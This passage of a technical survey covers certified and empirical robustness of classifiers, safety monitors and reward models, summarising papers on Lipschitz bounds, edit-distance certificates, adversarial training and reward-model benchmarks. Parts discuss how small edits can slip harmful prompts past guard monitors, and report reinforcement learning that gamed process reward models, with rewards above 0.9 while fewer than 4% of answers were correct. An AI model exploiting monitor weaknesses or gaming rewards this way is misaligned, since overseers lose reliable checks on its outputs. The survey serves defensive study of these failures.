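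Token vectors can't grow indefinitely, because the vocabulary is finite and most transformers rescale the vectors before each attention layer. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that when the vectors stay within a fixed size, the Lipschitz constant of a self-attention layer grows at most in proportion to the square root of the text's length. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 therefore raises the limit tenfold. Some inputs reach this rate of growth over a certain range of lengths, but others stay far below it. For example, if all the tokens are identical, the local constant is 1 at any length. A longer prompt can therefore make a guard model more sensitive to small changes, but doesn't always do so.

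In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the steepness of transformers throughout training. They capped the weights of each layer and combined the layers' Lipschitz constants into an upper bound for the whole network. The table shows models with 145 million parameters. Accuracy is the share of tokens in web text that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. An activation is an intermediate value that the network computes.

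| Enforced Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation observed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| None | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ trained on four times as much text as the others. The bounds in the table are upper limits, so they don't show that matching ordinary accuracy requires an extremely steep function. Newhouse and colleagues point to the small activations as a sign that their models operate far from the worst case. Accuracy also depends only on which score is highest, so dividing all the final scores of the 10²⁶⁴ model by 10²⁶³ would lower its bound to 10 and leave its accuracy at 39.5%, though every lead of one token over another would shrink by the same factor. The drop to 21.2% therefore measures the loss of accuracy from capping every layer tightly, which may be much greater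 than the loss that stability itself requires.

Their smaller experiments suggest that a model can be made stable without losing much performance. A transformer with a bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text better than a larger unconstrained model, although they warn that the larger one may have been poorly tuned. They also compared two image classifiers, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, that were both about 45% accurate on small colour photographs. On 2,000 test images, the classifier with the lower bound lost accuracy more gradually under attack, and fooling it required larger changes. Much more accurate classifiers exist for these photographs, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when accuracy is high.

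These bounds are hard to apply to a text monitor. Newhouse and colleagues measure a change by how far the most affected token's vector moves, so rewriting a whole prompt can count as no larger a change than replacing one word. Their token vectors start with a size of at most 1, so two of them can be up to 2 apart. Even with a bound of 10, replacing one word could change the output by up to 20.

### Distances counted in edits

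*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a version of the Lipschitz constant for text as the largest shift in a model's output from a single edit to the input (an insertion, deletion or substitution). The paper proves that limiting this shift at every input guarantees robustness overall, but that overall robustness guarantees only a limit on the average shift. If the average shift is 0.01, the output could still shift by 0.1 on up to a tenth of all inputs, and these could include all of a monitor's harmful inputs.

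Measuring changes in edits makes it practical to check every one-edit change to a short prompt. A 200-character prompt has about 38,000 neighbours one edit away, if each character can be any of the 95 on a standard English keyboard. An operator could run a small monitor on all of them and find the worst one exactly, which is impossible for an image whose pixels vary continuously. There are hundreds of millions of neighbours two edits away, so larger distances require a proof instead of an exhaustive search.

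Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, give such a proof for convolutional text classifiers, which are simpler than transformers. (Levenshtein distance is another name for edit distance.) They calculate the most that one edit can change the scores and hold this maximum to 1 during training. A label that wins by 2.3 will therefore still win after any two edits, and one run of the classifier is enough to establish this. The method is about 10,000 times faster than earlier ones.

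The guarantees are weak, though. On AG-News, a collection of news articles in four topics, the classifier was provably correct after any single edit for 38.80% of articles, and after any two edits for 13.93%. The four topics are equally common, so a classifier that gave every article the same topic would be correct for 25% of them after any number of edits. The classifier's robust accuracy may be higher than these figures, because the method can fail to verify an article even when no such edit would change its classification.

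Another approach makes almost any classifier stable by hiding most of the text from it. *RS-Del* (2023) makes many copies of an input and deletes each element, such as a word, from each copy with probability p. It then classifies the shortened copies and takes a vote. Suppose two texts differ by r replaced words. With probability pʳ, all of those words disappear and the two shortened copies are identical, so the share of votes for a label can differ between the texts by at most 1 − pʳ. If a share μ of the copies votes to flag a text and the threshold is ν, the text stays flagged as long as

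μ − 1 + pʳ ≥ ν.

Inserting or deleting words does no more damage than replacing them, and *CERT-ED* proves that this also holds for classifiers with more than two labels. An operator can check only a sample of the possible copies, so the guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%.

The formula makes it easy to calculate what must be given up for stability. The table assumes a prompt of 200 words, 98% of the copies voting to flag it, and a threshold of 50%. The last column gives the largest possible change in the votes when one word of the prompt is replaced.

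| Words deleted | Words left, on average | Edits the flag survives | Largest difference for one replaced word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 0 | 50 points |
| 70% | 60 | 1 | 30 points |
| 90% | 20 | 6 | 10 points |
| 99% | 2 | 65 | 1 point |

The recipe filter has to distinguish "2 hours" from "20 hours", which differ by one word. If it deletes 90% of the words and flags 95% of the copies of the dangerous advice, it must also flag at least 85% of the copies of the safe advice. A threshold between 85% and 95% could still separate them, but neither verdict would be guaranteed to survive a single edit. The table also makes high deletion rates look better than they are, because few classifiers would reach a 98% vote from two words of a prompt.

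A fixed deletion rate suits some text lengths better than others, since deleting 90% of a ten-word sentence leaves one word. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) let the rate depend on properties of the input. They report that the median number of texts covered by a guarantee rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude over earlier methods. For a 200-word text and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, that corresponds to only about five more word edits, because the text has about 12 million neighbours at one word edit and each further edit multiplies the count by millions.

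### Guarantees for harmful items only

An operator who cares mainly about missed harm can leave harmless items without a guarantee, as Kumar and colleagues do when they check shortened versions of a prompt. In *RS-Del*, the operator can give harmful items more protection than harmless ones by lowering the threshold. With 90% of the words deleted and a threshold of 50%, a harmful prompt and a harmless one can both withstand six edits if each gets 98% of the votes for the right label. If the operator instead flags everything that gets at least 20% of the votes for "harmful", the harmful prompt withstands 14 edits and the harmless prompt withstands one. As usual, the lower threshold also increases false positives.

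*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) builds the asymmetry into the classifier, whose score is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of features computed from the input. A convex function never falls below its tangent. In the simplest case, where the features are the inputs themselves, if an item's score is 2 above the threshold and the slope there is 0.5, any change smaller than 4 lowers the score by less than 2, so the item stays flagged. For most networks, the slope at one point gives only a lower estimate of how steep the function can be, but for a convex network it is enough to prove that the item will stay flagged under such changes.

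The proof doesn't work for items that the classifier passes, because the score may curve upward and cross the threshold sooner than the tangent predicts. Convexity also restricts what the monitor can learn, because if two items pass, every item on the straight line between their features must pass too. The paper argues that convex classifiers are flexible enough for inputs with many dimensions. Its guarantees use numerical distances between inputs, so applying them to typed text would require connecting those distances to edits.

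### Estimates for actual monitors

No company appears to have published a Lipschitz constant, a condition number or a certified radius for a monitor it has deployed. The closest work is on monitors that researchers built themselves. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three toxic-text classifiers based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They argue that a ball of fixed radius around a prompt has no clear meaning for text, so they worked with the classifiers' internal activations. They drew a region around the activations of known harmful prompts and used a verification program to check whether the classifier would pass any point inside it as harmless.

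With box-shaped regions, the program found such a point in every test of all three classifiers, even though their ordinary detection scores were high. This proves that the classifiers don't flag everything in the boxes, but not that a harmful prompt can get through, because a point in a box is a list of activations that perhaps no text produces. A box drawn around scattered points in many dimensions is also mostly empty space. Kezins and colleagues report that the GPT-2 and Llama classifiers kept robust coverage of 90% and 80% as the boundaries varied, while BERT's guarantees were volatile.

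Outsiders who can only query a company's monitor can establish a lower bound on its steepness but not an upper bound, which requires access to the weights. Guard models with public weights allow both. For a sample of short prompts, anyone with enough computing power could also run such a model on every version of each prompt that differs by one edit and report exactly how many flags remain. The result would cover only single edits, and someone would have to remove the versions in which the edit changed the meaning.

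## Experiments with image classifiers

Researchers have looked for a conflict between accuracy and stability in image classifiers for longer than in any other learned system. They have run much the same test on about a hundred networks published since 2018, so the results can show whether one quality improved as the other declined.

### Training on the worst change

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which a developer trains the network on images altered to fool it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, follow the usual recipe for CIFAR-10, the collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Brightness values run from 0 to 255, and a perturbation may change each of them by up to 8 levels, written 8/255. Each training image goes through these steps:

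1. Add a small random change within the limit.
2. Work out, for every brightness value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, and move it 2 levels in that direction.
3. Pull back any value that is now more than 8 levels from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten rounds.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce its error on the altered image.

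This takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues also balance performance on altered and unaltered images using a formula from Zhang and colleagues, who split robust error into ordinary error and boundary error.

To measure robust accuracy, researchers attack the test images and count those that the network still classifies correctly. Most use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and count an image only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. The result is an upper bound because the attacks can miss perturbations that would fool the network. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, records cases where a further attack lowered the measured accuracy. One network's robust accuracy fell from 75.28% to 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design, and another's fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers added images that had fooled a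 related network.

### The present gap

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 defended networks on the RobustBench leaderboard with undefended ones. The table combines its figures with the leaderboard's. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones. The last column gives the average loss over the defended networks for which Bunzel found an undefended network of exactly the same design.

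| Images | Largest change per value | Ordinary accuracy of the most robust network | Its robust accuracy | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 6% of unaltered photographs, and small changes make it misclassify another 20%. An ordinary network on the same leaderboard scores 94.78% on unaltered photographs and 0.0% under attack. In this comparison, adversarial training raises accuracy under attack from zero to almost three quarters and lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs by about one point. The comparison favours adversarial training, however, because the defended network is also larger and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images.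 The best undefended network of any design scores 99.5% on unaltered photographs, almost six points higher than the defended one.

The ImageNet figure could be too high, because the network uses the same add-on as the CIFAR-10 network whose score dropped by two points under an adapted attack. It could also be too low, because *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports beating the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points, which would put robust accuracy near 71%. RobustBench, whose newest entries date from 2024, doesn't list that network.

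### What size, data and compute have bought

The next table gives the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench from each year. It leaves out 2022, when no new network beat the previous year's best.

| Year | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

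Ordinary and robust accuracy both rise from each network in the table to the next. The 2018 network's successors gained 30 points of robust accuracy and more than six points of ordinary accuracy. The early networks were therefore far short of whatever limit exists, since a network at a hard limit could not be made more robust without losing ordinary accuracy.

Much of the improvement came from larger networks and more training images, many of them synthetic. Bartoldson and colleagues measured these effects by training networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They fitted the results with the formula

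loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The fit suggested that earlier developers had made their networks too large for the amount of data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, against 70.69% for an earlier one with 267 million.

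The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The study's best network took a little over 10²¹. The estimate is rough at best because it extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude, and it assumes that nobody finds a better training method.

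To see where the remaining errors came from, three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 examined the 2,629 altered photographs that fooled the best network. They judged that 727 no longer fitted their original labels. Some of these were unrecognisable, and for 39% of them, most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three raters from the research team are too few to settle the exact share, but the benchmark evidently counts as errors some answers that a person would also give.

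### Changes that alter the class

If a perturbation makes an image of a horse look like a deer to people, the benchmark still counts "horse" as the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues set out to produce such images. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only image collection on which networks could withstand large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the test image to resemble it as closely as the perturbation limit allowed. The program didn't use any network. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

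Forty people each labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered. The team counted a digit as changed if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the digit changed in 21% of the program's images and 26% of the handmade ones. With a limit of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. Another version of the program could change a few pixels by any amount. It altered the digit in 55% of cases, using about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

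Tramèr and colleagues then tested several networks on the program's images in which the digit had changed. In the table, "withstands" is the share of ordinary test digits that a network classifies correctly after an attack, and "agrees" is the share of changed digits that it gives the same new label as the people did. Binary-ABS is a robust network that does not rely on adversarial training.

| Network | Withstands 0.3 | Agrees at 0.3 | Withstands 0.4 | Agrees at 0.4 |
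|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The "agrees" columns are based on only about 21 and 37 images, but every defended network did worse than the undefended one, including on the images with a few changed pixels.

The same problem appeared in a network whose developers had proved that it keeps the original label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 images at that limit, the network kept the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched the people's only 63% of the time (60% according to the paper's introduction). On the 50 handmade images, they matched 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label remains the right answer after any change within the limit.

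The size of the perturbation set largely determines which error a network makes. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives an image x a different true class. If a developer trains for stability up to a limit ε below ε*(x), meaningless changes larger than ε can still flip the network's answer. If ε is above ε*(x), a network that is stable up to ε must give the same answer even after a change that alters the true class. ε* also differs from image to image. Suppose it is 0.2 for a 3 that looks like a 5, and 0.5 for a clearly drawn 0. Training with ε = 0.3 makes the network over-invariant around the 3 and leaves the 0 unprotected against meaningless changes between 0.3 and 0.5.

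A better measure of distance would solve this if it placed every image of the same class as x closer to x than any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself. With such a measure, a developer could store one example of each digit and correctly label every new image by giving it the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a developer with a perfect classifier could construct the measure by setting the distance between two images to 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 otherwise.

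The choice of ε explains only part of the over-invariance. Networks trained with limits below 0.1 were also more over-invariant than the undefended one, although such small changes should rarely change which digit an image shows. Over-invariance also extended past the training limit, whereas robustness dropped sharply near it, from 92% to 7% in the table. A network trained at 0.2 was already worse than the undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

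Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the training images contain clues that are too robust. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and small changes to the image hardly affect it, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8. A network that relies on such clues does well on both ordinary and attacked test images, because neither set includes images in which the clue points to the wrong digit. Training on randomly rotated and shifted digits weakened these clues and brought the networks closer to the human labels. The networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network.

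These experiments also limit what we can conclude from the class separations that Yang and colleagues measured. Half the smallest separation in MNIST is 0.37, yet a perturbation of 0.3 changed which digit human raters saw in more than a fifth of cases.

### How much data robustness takes

People classify photographs accurately and aren't fooled by most small changes, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must be possible for most images. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, argue that networks fail to achieve this mainly because they are trained on too few examples.

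Their first theorem describes problems where accuracy is easy to learn but robustness is practically impossible to learn. Suppose a developer has 1,000 training examples, each with 16 large features, equal to +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. Some rule assigns a label to every combination of the large features, and the sign of the tiny feature always matches the label. A classifier that uses the tiny feature is always right, but a tiny change can erase that feature, and the label can then be determined only from the large features, using the rule. The training examples reveal the labels of at most 1.5% of the 65,536 combinations of large features. If the rule could be anything, no learning method can do better than chance on the rest, so its robust accuracy is below 51% on average. A classifier that used the rule would always be right, even after the tiny feature was erased. Each additional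 large feature doubles the number of examples needed.

Real images follow more regular rules than this, so Prach and Lampert tested how much the amount of data matters in practice. They used networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which makes it possible to guarantee that small changes to an image won't alter the answer. They allowed changes with a Euclidean length of up to 36/255, or about 0.14. They trained on different fractions of CIFAR-10 while keeping the total computation fixed. Each doubling of the data raised the share of test images with a guaranteed correct answer by about five percentage points. More computation on the same images helped much less. With all 50,000 images, the guaranteed share was 93% on the training images but only 62% on the test images, so the network was large enough to fit its training images robustly, but that robustness did not fully generalise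 to new ones.

CIFAR-10 also contains faint but useful clues, like the tiny feature in the theorem and the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' example. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 components, ordered by how much the images vary along them, and removed the first 512. The remaining components carried 2% of the variation. An ordinary network trained on them still classified 85% of test images correctly, while the network with the guarantee got 9% right, about the same as guessing.

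In another experiment, Prach and Lampert trained one network design with different settings of the same loss function. One setting gave 93.2% ordinary accuracy but no guarantees against small perturbations. Another gave 76.8% ordinary accuracy and guarantees for 61.7% of images. No setting in between did well on both measures. Developers with 50,000 training images therefore face a steep trade-off, though more data could reduce it. Another group's network reached 78.1% guaranteed accuracy using a million generated photographs, but it also had a more careful design. Prach and Lampert estimate that the simplest robust method, which copies the label of the nearest training image, would need at least 10³¹ images for CIFAR-10.

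In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues later found that data had a much smaller effect. They compared 36 existing networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks made visible changes that don't stop people from recognising the subject, such as adding coloured patterns over the picture or using a drawing in place of a photograph, with no limit on the pixel changes. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a 3.2-point fall in the attacks' success rate, and a tenfold increase in network size with a 13.4-point fall.

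This is only an indirect test of Prach and Lampert's claim, because the kinds of change differ and the comparison covers networks built by different groups. Networks trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the effects of data and size are hard to separate. Data quality also seems to matter. DINOv2, trained on a carefully selected collection, had the lowest attack success rate at 10.3%, slightly lower than that of networks trained on about 155 times as many images. Even a large dataset may add little robustness if it contains few of the relevant variations.

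### From pixels to monitors

If a monitor's detection rate falls when it is made more robust, that alone doesn't show whether it has reached a hard limit. Past results on CIFAR-10 suggest testing this by training again with more data or a larger model and checking whether detection and robustness both improve. Prach and Lampert's network showed a steep trade-off, though human performance on the same task suggests that a trade-off that large is avoidable. A similar trade-off in one trained monitor would therefore be weak evidence that the theorems on conflict apply to it.

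More data may be harder to get for a monitor than for an image classifier. An image generator can produce millions of images of horses with fairly reliable labels. The examples a monitor most needs are requests that differ only slightly from harmful ones, and somebody has to decide whether each of them is harmful.

The percentages don't transfer to safety monitors. CIFAR-10's classes are equally common, so robust accuracy doesn't show how many rare harmful items a monitor would catch while flagging 1% of harmless ones. The perturbations have no direct counterpart in text either. A limit of 8/255 lets all 3,072 values in a photograph shift slightly at once, whereas text changes by whole characters. The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, as the chicken sentences showed, and Tramèr and colleagues found that pixel distance has the same fault.

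## Experiments with reward models

Reward models take text as input, so they must handle the same typos and paraphrases as a text monitor. They also compare answers in pairs, which lets researchers test stability by altering both answers without changing which is better, and separately test discrimination by making a small edit that turns a right answer into a wrong one.

### Learning from pairs of answers

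Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked as better. The Bradley–Terry model converts the scores r of the two answers into the probability that the marked answer is the better one:

P = σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training minimises the average of −ln P. Equal scores give P = 50% and a loss of 0.69. A lead of 1 gives P = 73% and a loss of 0.31, and a lead of 3 gives P = 95% and a loss of 0.05.

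The loss depends only on the lead, however similar the two texts are. If they differ by a single wrong word, a loss of 0.05 requires that word to change the score by 3, much as the filter had to separate the two chicken sentences. But if the training data contains few such pairs, the model can reach a low average loss without scoring the texts in them very differently. It can rely on features that usually accompany better answers, such as length.

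### Why optimisation makes errors worse

A reward model's errors matter more when a developer uses its scores to choose or train something. Suppose a language model writes 64 equally good answers, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average error is zero for an answer picked at random but about 2.3 for the answer with the highest score, because the reward model usually overrates the answer it scores highest.

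Reinforcement learning goes further because it changes the model that writes the answers, which can then write kinds of answers absent from the training pairs. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with process reward models, which score each step of a solution. A small language model was trained on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using only these scores as feedback. The rewards rose above 0.9 out of 1, while fewer than 4% of the answers were correct. About 43% of the increase in reward came from style. One reward model encouraged elaborate but flawed reasoning, and another encouraged solutions with so little content that they contained few errors.

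### Changes that should not matter

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reward models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, that ranked near the top of a standard test, RewardBench, in December 2024. Seven output a score, and three are language models that choose between two answers. The researchers altered RewardBench's prompts and answers in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. Nine use fixed templates, ten imitate natural noise such as typos and paraphrases, and nine target code, mathematics or safety.

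The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the models that did best and worst under five of the transformations.

| Transformation | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the prompt and answers | +4 | −2 |
| Typing errors in 30% of words | +6 | −17 |
| Answer formats of right and wrong maths solutions swapped | +1 | −23 |
| Every line of both programs labelled "bad" | +22 | −20 |
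| Right program labelled "bad", wrong program labelled "good" | −35 | −86 |

In RewardBench's maths problems, every right answer appears in a box and every wrong one under a heading, so a model can score well by recognising the format. Swapping the formats exposes this. The misleading labels on the programs reduced accuracy far more, leaving eight of the ten models below the 50% that guessing would give.

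Paraphrasing also reduced accuracy, for example from 83% to 68% for a model with 27 billion parameters. Some of this drop may be legitimate, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and the researchers checked only a small number by hand. The scoring model that was most accurate on the originals lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

These figures understate the instability. Wu and colleagues did not search for the changes that would most damage each model, so worst-case accuracy would be lower. Accuracy also changes only when a different answer gets the higher score. If P falls from 95% to 55%, the right answer still scores higher, but only slightly. That wouldn't matter for a guard model whose label stayed the same, but it matters in reinforcement learning, which uses the size of the scores. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the fall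 in P under ten kinds of realistic change and tests whether the average fall is larger than chance would explain.

### What the paraphrase penalty cost

Wu and colleagues then trained their own reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For an answer y with a human rating s and a paraphrase y′, they minimised

(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(y′))², with α = 10.

If the rating is 4 and the model scores the answer 3.8 and its paraphrase 3.3, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 2.5. Training therefore mainly reduces the gap between the two scores, although only the first term keeps the model distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

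The next table compares this model with one trained in the standard way on the same data. Chat Hard contains conversations where the better answer is harder to identify, and Reasoning covers code and mathematics. The drop is accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on the transformed versions.

| Part of the test | Originals: standard → penalty | Transformed: standard → penalty | Drop: standard → penalty |
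|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 |

The penalty reduced the drop in every part, but a smaller drop isn't necessarily an improvement, because a model that guessed would have no drop. In Chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, of which 4.3 came from higher accuracy on transformed inputs and 3.1 from lower accuracy on the originals. In Chat Hard, where Wu and colleagues report that the penalty roughly halved the drop, more than half of the reduction came from lower accuracy on the originals.

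In Safety, the penalty lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on the originals and 2.2 points on the transformed versions. The gap between them shrank only because accuracy fell more on the originals.

Whether the penalty is worth using depends on what share of real inputs resemble the transformed ones. Based on the table, the penalised model makes fewer errors overall if that share exceeds about 42% in Chat, 54% in Chat Hard or 35% in Reasoning. In Safety, it makes more errors regardless of the share.

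Wu and colleagues regard accuracy on the transformed versions as the better guide to quality, because a model can do well on the originals by learning the test's quirks, such as the boxed answers. Losing accuracy on the originals might then be harmless or even a good sign. This is a reasonable reading of the results for Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning, but not of the loss in Safety. They suggest that loss occurred because the training data contained no examples specifically about safety. But the data also contained none specifically about code or arithmetic, and accuracy on transformed Reasoning problems still rose.

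On the Safety part of the test, the drop for paraphrases alone shrank from 11.8 points to 3.9, so accuracy on paraphrased inputs probably rose by about two points. The loss came from the other transformations. The model seems to have become more robust here to paraphrasing, which it was trained on, while getting worse at the rest.

The penalised model was nevertheless more useful for choosing answers. Wu and colleagues had a language model write 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked one. A second language model, used as a judge, preferred the penalised model's choices in up to 59% of comparisons. The advantage persisted among answers of nearly equal length. However, the judge had also written the paraphrases used in training, so the penalised model may have learned some of the judge's preferences from them.

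### Changes that should matter

Testing whether a reward model can tell good answers from bad ones requires answers that look alike but differ in quality. Many older tests pair an answer from a strong language model with one from a weak model, so a reward model can often pick the better answer by its polish. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) instead uses GPT-4o to write both answers. For the chat questions, GPT-4o also inserted factual errors into one answer, and people checked the results.

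In one pair, the right answer describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model gave the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, so P is only 50.2%. It gave a longer version of the wrong answer a higher score than either, 4.66. The near-tie is an over-invariance error, like those of the digit classifiers that kept their label after the digit had changed.

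Liu and colleagues wrote each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. Comparing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. The model with the best average in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose correctly in 74.7% of comparisons between answers in the same style. Its accuracy was 89.0% when the right answer had the more elaborate style, but only 46.6% when the wrong one did. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that a model that judged only content would do well in all three cases. A few models show the opposite pattern. SOLAR-10.7B chose correctly in 69.4% of comparisons when the wrong answer was more elaborate and 57.5% when the right one was, so it apparently favours plain answers.

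The same-style comparisons are the best measure of discrimination, because the others also test whether a model can ignore style. But even in same-style pairs, the difference between the answers isn't always small. The mathematics and code pairs are separate attempts at the same problem, which may differ in many ways besides the error. The safety pairs set a refusal against a full answer, so the two texts have little in common. Skywork's 95.7% accuracy on safety is therefore little evidence that it would notice a small edit that made an answer dangerous. On the chat questions, where the errors were inserted deliberately, it averaged 69.5% across all styles.

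Newer reward models may do better than these 2024 figures, but researchers still use the test. *RightDiff* (2026) pairs it with RewardBench, which rarely reveals insensitivity to subtle differences in content. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that models have nearly reached the maximum score on RewardBench, and that the benchmark favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. High accuracy on RewardBench's original examples is therefore limited evidence that a reward model discriminates well.

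### Whether the same models do well on both tests

Three of the reward models that Wu and colleagues tested are also among the 20 best in Liu and colleagues' results. The last two columns below are averages over 24 of the 28 transformations, excluding paraphrases, back-translation and two kinds of typo.

| Model | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate | Accuracy after transformation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
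| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.2% | 53.0% | 74% | 13 points |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 71.6% | 50.7% | 76% | 14 points |
| GRM-Llama3-8B-rewardmodel-ft | 70.6% | 45.1% | 68% | 23 points |

The model that was worst at telling right answers from wrong ones was also the least stable. If better discrimination required less stability, that model would tend to be the most stable. But three models are too few to establish a relationship, and their scores on the same-style comparisons differ by less than three points.

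Other reward models are stable without discriminating well. Tiwari and colleagues rephrased mathematical solutions, or made them longer or shorter, and scored them with two 7-billion-parameter process reward models. The vast majority of rewards changed by less than 0.1. When the researchers attached each solution to an unrelated question, the Skywork model's reward typically fell by about 0.8, but the Qwen model's hardly changed. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, some of the Qwen model's rewards fell to nearly zero and many others barely changed, while the Skywork model's rewards usually fell by less. The two models were about equally stable under rewording but missed different errors, so stability alone can't explain what they missed.

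*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score how well a robot followed an instruction. Some were accurate on average but changed their scores when the instruction was reworded, while others gave stable scores that were consistently wrong. Models trained specifically to score robots were much more stable than general-purpose ones, and size alone did not make a model stable.

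### Training for both at once

The paraphrase penalty trains a model on what it should ignore. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also train it on what it should notice. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of pairs to the training data:

1. A language model lists qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make one of these better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
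2. The researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the reward model learns to score them equally, whatever their length or style.

When two answers should tie, the loss is −½[ln σ(z) + ln σ(−z)], where z is the difference between their scores. This is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they are 2 apart. The preference pairs use the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which falls as the right answer's score rises relative to the other's. Training therefore pushes scores apart when the difference between the answers matters and together when it doesn't.

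In one experiment, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench's original inputs from 80.6% to 85.2%, and on transformed inputs from 60.0% to 67.9%. The gap between the two shrank from about 21 points to 17, entirely because accuracy on transformed inputs improved. Accuracy on the original safety inputs rose from 76.1% to 83.5%, whereas the paraphrase penalty had lowered it.

On the originals, Crome improved the average and the results for Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning with each of three base models and two ways of comparing answers. Chat accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.5 points in all six combinations, from above 92%.

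The comparison with Wu and colleagues' penalty is not controlled, because the two groups used different training data and base models. Srivastava and colleagues also had to rebuild the transformed test because it had not yet been released. More importantly, Crome adds information about quality from another language model, which paraphrasing does not. Its success resembles that of image classifiers that improved in both ordinary and robust accuracy when trained on more data.

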